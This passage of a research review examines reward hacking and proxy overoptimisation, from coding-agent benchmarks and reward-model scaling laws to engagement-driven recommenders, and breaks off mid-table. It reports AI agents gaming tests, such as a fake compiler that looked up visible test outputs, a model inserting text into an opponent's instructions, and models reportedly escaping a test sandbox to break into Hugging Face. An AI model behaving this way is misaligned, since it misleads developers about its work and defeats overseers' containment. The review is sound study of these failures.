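*SpecBench* appears to give the clearest evidence that stronger models cheat less. In each of its 30 tasks, a coding agent must build a whole program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that check each feature separately, while held-out tests check the same features in combination. The benchmark measures reward hacking by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate. This gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

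But the gap doesn't distinguish cheating from inability. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100% minus the held-out score. Suppose two models both pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 80% of the held-out tests while the other passes 50%. Their gaps are 18 and 48 points, even if the second model didn't cheat. Because the visible scores are so similar, models that are better at programming would have smaller gaps almost by definition.

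The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, which supports this reading. A much more common kind of failure was a database whose features worked separately but couldn't share information, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Such failures still matter to a developer who relies on the visible tests, because the proxy overstates the program's quality. But they are little evidence of whether a larger model would be more likely to exploit tests deliberately.

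The models differed in capability, but they also came from several companies and ran in different agent software, which controls how a model edits files and runs tests. One strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods the researchers tried. MMLU score roughly measures capability, not parameter count.

Selecting for a proxy score can make the result worse even when the model's capacity doesn't change. In one run on a task to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent produced both a genuine compiler and a fake. The genuine compiler had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The fake looked up the correct output for each visible test in a table of about 2,900 lines. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software replaced the genuine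 compiler with the fake because the fake had the higher visible score.

The gap near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) grew with the length of the task, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Developers tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so the gap they see in practice may not shrink even though it would on a fixed task.

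### Rates at the frontier

Rates of reward hacking differ greatly among more recent models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The rates below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
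| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, the Austrian news site Heute interprets the last two figures as showing cheating on more than half of all tasks. These figures apply only to the tracker's scenarios, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

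The most capable models may cheat less on these scenarios, but the table can't show that capacity is the reason. Companies train on different data, use different amounts of reinforcement learning, and differ in how carefully they remove exploitable tasks from training. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must remove such tasks to stop models converging on unintended solutions. A company that trains its models specifically against cheating could lower the rate at any size. Whether a company publishes its models' weights doesn't explain the differences either. Several open-weight models did badly, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, did worse, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

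Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploitation. Every frontier model they tested exploited its instructions to some extent, and rates were highest in Grok 4 and lowest in Claude models. *SpecBench* cites another benchmark, by Thaman (2026), on which reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. If a company's largest model also gets the most reinforcement learning, a comparison of its models would make the increase from that training look like an effect of size.

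To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes using the same data, training procedure and exploitable tasks. Yao et al. and Beigi et al. come closest, but their largest models with reported results had 32 and 14 billion parameters respectively, and neither group trained a model near the 2026 frontier.

Comparisons between models also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the records of its evaluations for cheating, which it defines as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its measured rates as lower bounds. If larger models cheat more subtly, the monitor may miss a larger share of their cheating. Suppose a small model cheats on 10% of tasks and the monitor catches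 90% of the cases, while a larger one cheats on 15% and the monitor catches half. The measured rates would be 9% and 7.5%, so the larger model would appear to cheat less even though it cheated more.

### How often and how badly

Even an accurate exploit rate doesn't measure how much damage each exploit does. Suppose a small model exploits the tests on 40 of 100 programming jobs, and each exploit is obvious enough to repair in an hour. A larger model exploits them on only 2 of the 100, but leaves faults hidden so deep in the software that each takes 50 hours to repair. The larger model exploits the tests one-twentieth as often, but its exploits take 100 hours to repair in total, compared with 40 for the small model's.

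Averaging over different kinds of hack also hides how serious the hacks are. In the games used by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's average hack rate of 10.0% came entirely from exploiting bugs in the game code. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20.2%, but it also inserted text into its opponent's instructions in 31.4% of the runs that allowed it, which most other models rarely or never did. Manipulating another agent is a more serious failure than exploiting a bug.

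There are good reasons to expect reward hacking to become more severe as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that more capable agents may be better equipped to find complex exploits that are hard to monitor. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, and that models may cheat more severely when an easier path is blocked. Developers also give capable agents more tools and permissions, so a single failure can do more harm.

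A hacking rate would count an attack on an outside company the same as an edited test file. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their protected test environment unnoticed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heute calls the break-in a prime example of reward hacking.

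## What happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward model?

Developers can give a learned reward model more parameters or more training comparisons, which they can't do with a unit test. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can raise a reward model's score before the true reward starts to fall, and how that point depends on the size of each model.

### A gold model in place of people

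Measuring the fall with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of optimisation. The researchers therefore used a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It came from earlier work on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The researchers created 100,000 comparisons by using the gold model to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and recording the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

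They then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 series against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores did not influence the optimisation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy chose as n grew.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
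|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest out of 10, but out of 100 it scored a fluent, wrong answer highest. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the last row shows, but the gold score averaged over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

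The last row also shows a limit of the design, since the gold model scores the pothole slightly above the sponge and few people would agree. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it doesn't capture any difference between the gold model and human judgement.

### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They found that two simple formulas fit the curves:

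Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant a describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and b describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the gain is ad − bd². Its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence, d², is 6.25 nats. By the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, this corresponds to n of about 1,400.

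| b (with a = 1) | Distance at the peak | KL divergence | n | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 nats | about 200 billion | 2.5 |

Halving b doubles both the distance and the gain at the peak. But n grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so reaching the peak for the smaller b would take an impractically large n, and a developer with such a proxy could keep raising n without ever seeing the gold score fall. Even with b = 0.2, going well past the peak does little harm, since the gain is still 1.16 at n = 60,000.

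For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain peaks at b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and the gain is 1.36. Lowering b by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. A small error in estimating b therefore leads to a large error in deciding when to stop.

Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy scores.

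They also interpret the constants using the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to random error in the proxy. Normally distributed error of that kind can't make the average true reward fall (see Section 2), so they attribute b mostly to extremal error, which appears as the policy starts to give answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

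### A larger proxy and a larger policy

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, b fell as the proxy reward model grew, smoothly enough to predict the peak for other proxy sizes. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy, so the improvement came almost entirely from the smaller b. Enlarging the proxy therefore made the peak higher and moved it further away.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

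To test the effect of policy size, the researchers kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the larger policy did not find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

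One of their hypotheses is that training on a reward reweights the answers the starting policy already gives. If so, a larger policy would start with a better imitation of the human-written answers it learned from, but it would not optimise the proxy more strongly.

This result comes from only two policy sizes, one five times the other, though it is often taken to mean that policy size doesn't matter for overoptimisation. The behaviour of Pan and colleagues' simulated agents sometimes changed abruptly from one model size to the next, and a comparison of two models could easily miss such a change. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trends.

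### When one network plays both parts

Many developers now train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. It relies on the formula for the optimum of training with a KL penalty, which Section 3 used to calculate the odds of an exploit. Turned around, that formula assigns an implied reward to every answer:

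implied reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

If β is 0.1 and training doubles one answer's probability and halves another's, the first answer's implied reward is 0.14 (0.1 × log 4) higher than the second's. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards agree with the comparisons.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, the models' win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Some loosely constrained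 runs performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fit about as well.

The smallest model overoptimised most. Under the same settings it moved much further from its starting point, and its quality began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none under IPO.

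Reliance on answer length may be part of the reason. Length explained far more of the variation in implied reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more, at any model size, when a tight KL constraint left the model little room to change. The researchers hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length, which then mislead it on unfamiliar answers. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the overoptimisation, so length can't have been the only feature involved.

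In DPO the same network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so making it larger enlarges both. The improvement with size could come entirely from a better implied reward, which would agree with what Gao and colleagues found for larger proxies. The experiment is therefore compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters, and it doesn't show that a larger policy would be safer against a fixed proxy.

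### Further evidence on policy size

Later studies of a fixed learned reward find that larger policies gain less from it or end up better overall, but their results conflict on whether larger policies also go wrong sooner.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size. They tested the policies on tasks with known right answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that larger policies benefited less from the training. This extends the earlier finding to a much larger model, but it is not evidence that larger policies exploit the reward model more. A policy that already solves most of the problems has less to gain, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may be unable to tell the policy's good answers from its best ones. In a separate test, the reward kept rising with further training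 data but performance improved little, so the gap between the proxy and true rewards widened without a clear fall in the true reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring their answers. Scores from a stronger panel of graders peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest. By the end of training, these scores had fallen only 0.45% to 1.81% below their peaks.

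Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite order in one experiment. They trained policies to write short stories, with a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge. At each step the policy wrote two new stories, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. When the judge reasoned in writing before deciding, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still at or near their best at the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130.

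The 8-billion-parameter policy also had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training at that peak would still prefer it. An earlier peak in training steps need not mean an earlier peak in KL divergence, which is how Gao and colleagues compared their policies, because a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies were better throughout the range of sizes. Raychev and his co-authors ran each setting only once, and they say that the curves don't identify a mechanism.

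*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the two capacities. The experiment crossed policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of several sizes on school mathematics problems. Each judge was given the problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. The table shows results for judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column shows the change in how often the judge accepted wrong answers, on a scale where 0% is its starting rate and 100% means it accepted all of them.

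| Judge | Policy | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after 150 steps | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 98% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% | 43% | 97% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% | 25% | 82% |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% | 59% | 65% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% | 61% | 41% |

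The judge's size mattered much more than the policy's, which made only a small difference. Even the best judge only kept accuracy from falling and did not raise it. The same training with the correct answers as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which shows that the judges' errors kept that policy from improving. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even when rewarded with the correct answers.

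The effect of policy size on how quickly the policy fooled the judge depended on the threshold Wang chose. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took about 90 steps to get the judge halfway to accepting every wrong answer, while the smaller policy took about 192. At a 30% threshold, the difference almost disappeared (45 steps against 49). With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was slightly slower at the 30% threshold.

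Some researchers expect the capability gap between policy and judge to determine how bad the exploitation gets. In a comparison chosen in advance to test this, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy exploited a judge six times its size 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited a judge five times its size. This result favours the judge's own quality over the gap as the explanation. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policies, whereas the worry about future systems is about policies more capable than their judges. The 12 combinations of policy and judge are also too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

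A policy can exploit a judge that is stronger than it is. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, given enough training, discovered patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A weak policy can do this because training lets it make a very large number of attempts and keep whatever scores well.

### How much optimisation the data can support

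A reward model can pass on only what it has learned about the judge's preferences, so the number of comparisons should limit how much optimisation is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy.

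The derivation assumes a simple model in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. The comparisons are the only source of information about the rewards.

Two separate limits then apply. A change of K nats can raise the average of a normal distribution by at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can't do better on average than picking the best of these, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution grows only as σ√(2 log m). Combining the limits gives

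gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt.

| Comparisons | KL divergence beyond which the limit stops rising | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.9 nats | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 |

Each tenfold increase in data allows about 2.3 more nats of divergence and yields less improvement than the last. A developer who permits less divergence than the data supports gives up some of the possible gain, while permitting more risks overoptimisation with no added benefit.

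Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the peak gold score, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

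There is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence that they follow this exact curve. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, a fit statistically indistinguishable from the proposed law's, and it did slightly better than the law when the labels contained realistic noise. The square root was a better fit only for the larger proxies, and for the middle size only when the labels were free of noise. The tests selected or reweighted answers from one fixed policy and did not train one, so the law has not yet been tested under reinforcement learning.

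The theory explains why optimisation stops helping but not why it starts to do harm. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy whose score for each answer is the best possible estimate of its true reward, given the comparisons. With more optimisation against such a proxy, the average true reward levels off but never falls. The fall in real experiments must come from proxies whose scores are not the best possible estimates, for example because they extend a pattern such as "longer is better" too far.

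The limit also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent, meaning that learning that one answer is good gives no information about any other answer. A pretrained reward model, however, has already learned a lot about what makes answers good and can generalise from a few comparisons to many new answers. The limit is therefore a guide to how returns to data diminish, but a real reward model might exceed it.

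### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the preferred answer higher in a fixed set of comparisons. Several experiments show that the more accurate reward model is not always the better one to train against.

Raychev and his co-authors compared two kinds of judge for short stories. Answer-Only judges were trained by imitation to output a verdict directly, while Thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing first. Both kinds were trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

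The researchers then trained policies with each kind of judge, in eight settings with matched judge and policy sizes. In seven of them, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which means the gold judge would prefer the stronger policy's story about 67% of the time.

In one run, a policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. By the end, a policy trained with a far less accurate off-the-shelf Thinking judge had a slightly higher gold rating. In another test, an earlier checkpoint of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3% accuracy.

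Raychev and colleagues attach several caveats to the comparison:

- The two kinds of judge differed in their training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so reasoning may not be the cause.
- The gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, and it may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges.
- In a small follow-up, a different and larger judge preferred the Answer-Only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference at all.
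- A high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy had the same opening line.

The second caveat looks the most serious, because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the opposite result. In that paper, judges that reasoned trained much better policies than judges that did not, but only if they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned at enough length. In both studies, the gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained by judges that worked more like it, so neither result shows which kind of judge would produce better answers for people.

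There is better evidence for the more general finding that accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy quality. Rafailov et al. found that among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no visible relationship with the quality of the policy.

One reason is that accuracy doesn't reflect the direction of errors. Suppose two judges each choose the worse story in 20% of pairs. The first errs at random, so its mistakes push the policy in different directions and partly cancel. The second errs only in favour of stories with a surprise ending, so the policy soon writes nothing but surprise endings. As the policy changes, the judge has to compare different pairs, and the second judge's error rate can climb far above 20%.

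A reward model must also separate good answers from bad ones clearly enough for training to make progress. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad answer 0.50 ranks them perfectly but barely changes the policy at each step. One that usually gives 1 and 0, with occasional mistakes, changes it roughly 100 times as much.

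*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) confirmed this in experiments. The variance of the rewards over the starting policy's answers strongly predicted how much both the proxy reward and the true reward rose in the first round of training. Variance and accuracy together predicted the rise in true reward better than either did alone. Early in training, an imperfect proxy could even work better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxy and sometimes fell, so whether a reward model is a good choice can depend on how long the training runs.

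Some training methods remove part of this effect. GRPO, the algorithm in Wang's experiment, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so the two reward models in the example above would differ much less in how strongly they influence the model being trained.

### Larger reward models can still prefer flawed answers

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy within one model family and trained every proxy on the same data. Published reward models also differ in their data and training, and size is a much weaker guide for developers choosing among them.

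*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other contained a deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority, a missing step in the argument or a missing caveat. For the legal and policy questions, the two answers had almost the same length, so a model couldn't choose correctly by length alone. The table shows how often some of the models gave the good answer the higher score (guessing would give 50%).

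| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model did worse overall than the models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In Liu and colleagues' results, it was ahead of each of them on six of the 13 kinds of flaw, behind on five and level on two, which contradicts their statement that it did worse than both on most kinds. Its average was lower mainly because it did poorly on answers to a slightly different question from the one in the prompt, and the test contains many such answers.

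Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model scored about 10 percentage points higher, which agrees with the earlier finding that larger proxies make fewer errors. But the improvement was very uneven: the score rose from 51% to 91% on one kind of answer that sides too readily with the user, rose only from 74% to 77% on answers with their caveats removed, and fell from 81% to 75% on one kind of fake authority. A policy optimised against the larger model would still find flaws that the model rewards.

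This test used prepared answers and didn't train a policy, so it can't show how quickly optimisation would find those flaws. Wang did train policies, and also found large differences between judges of similar size. The experiment trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy against three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo families. The judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 37%, 67% and 85% of the maximum possible increase.

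## What do recommender systems show about optimising engagement?

Companies mostly train recommender systems to raise *engagement*, meaning user actions that a server can log, such as clicking, watching, replying and sharing. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, whereas recommender systems affect real users, as well as creators who adapt their videos and posts to whatever the system promotes. The evidence is less clear than a laboratory experiment's, because companies often change several things at once and publish few of their results.

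### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

A large service has too many items to score them all for every visitor, so it usually works in two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks candidate videos and a second ranks them.

Many ranking systems predict several kinds of engagement for each candidate, multiply each prediction by a weight, and sort the candidates by the total. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter is now X, and the description X published with its newer code still defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

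Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.50 |
| A political provocation | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |

The provocation goes to the top of the feed, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

This process contains at least three proxies. A logged event stands in for a user's reaction, though a comment can express either delight or disgust. The weights stand in for how much each event matters. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a video ranker with several competing objectives, and KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains that engineers tuned its weights by hand. The third proxy is a headline number, such as total watch time, which stands in for whether the service has improved.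 Companies test each new version of the ranker on some of their users and compare this number with that of the old version.

The neural network only makes the predictions. Even if the percentages in the table were exactly right, the provocation would still rank first, because the mistake is in what the events are taken to mean and how many points they earn.

### YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

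YouTube has changed its proxy repeatedly. By 2011 its staff had noticed that people click on videos they don't want. In an example from YouTube's account of its recommendations, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on one promising title after another and finds fans talking in their bedrooms. If the proxy is clicks, each of those videos counts as a success. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%.

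An engineering executive, Cristos Goodrow, had argued for the change in an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time." *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes his reasoning that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. But this is an assumption about viewers, and treating it as a definition means no evidence could show that watch time is a poor measure of their happiness.

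People did much of the optimisation that followed. YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time. In 2016 alone they found about 150. If each added 0.2%, they would have raised watch time by about 35%. Keeping the product versions that score best selects on the proxy much as best-of-n does, and it can continue for years without anyone enlarging the network.

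Around 2015 YouTube began surveying viewers about their satisfaction. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because most people don't answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the missing ratings and checks it against answers held back from training. This model is a learned reward model like those in the previous section.

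The survey measure also has flaws. As YouTube describes it, a 20-minute video rated four stars earns four times as much valued watchtime as a 5-minute video rated five stars. Viewers may also be satisfied with a video that taught them something false. YouTube gives the example of people who enjoy videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses human evaluators to identify such videos so that it can recommend them less. A YouTube director quoted by the trade site PPC Land says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

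One episode suggests that part of the original problem was that the tests were too short. YouTube stopped recommending sensational tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. According to Goodrow, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above its old level. A team that judged the change on the first three weeks would have rejected it, even though watch time, the team's own proxy, later rose. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened at Georgetown University, says companies still reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

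It is hard to say how much the surveys helped viewers. Stray found no public evaluation of the results, and in its own account, which is also an argument for its policies, YouTube doesn't say how much satisfaction rose.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would aim for more "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family. The company had reasonable grounds for this, as its researchers cited studies that linked active use of social media to well-being and passive scrolling to feeling worse, and it surveyed thousands of people about which content they found meaningful.

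To rank posts, however, Facebook needed something it could count. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) use internal documents to describe the resulting scale in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. The scale, as reported, did not distinguish a friendly conversation from a quarrel.

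A post by the news publisher BuzzFeed about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multiplier. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

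By Facebook's business measures, the change mostly worked. Comments fell more slowly than before, and in tests the number of daily users mostly improved. Time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant ones. But many users surveyed by Facebook in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers also concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

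These reports vary in strength as evidence. The party was estimating its own behaviour and had a reason to blame Facebook, as did BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain it without any effect from the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

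A test within Facebook provides better evidence because it changed only one component of the score. The ranking gave extra credit to posts that it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Reducing this credit for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, but when staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg didn't want to if it would reduce engagement. A team leader summarised his position: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, so managers were by then protecting the score from a change meant to improve what people saw.

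Publishers and political parties also optimise their posts, which experiments with a fixed set of answers leave out. Even if the ranking network had never changed, the posts it ranked would have become more provocative each month, because the people writing them had learned what it promoted.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In an audit later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Milli and colleagues measured the effect of Twitter's engagement-based ranking from outside the company. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so differences between the two feeds are due to the ranking.

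Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also answered questions about bias, hostility and their feelings towards each side. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the engagement-based feed scored higher.

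| Measure | Difference from chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
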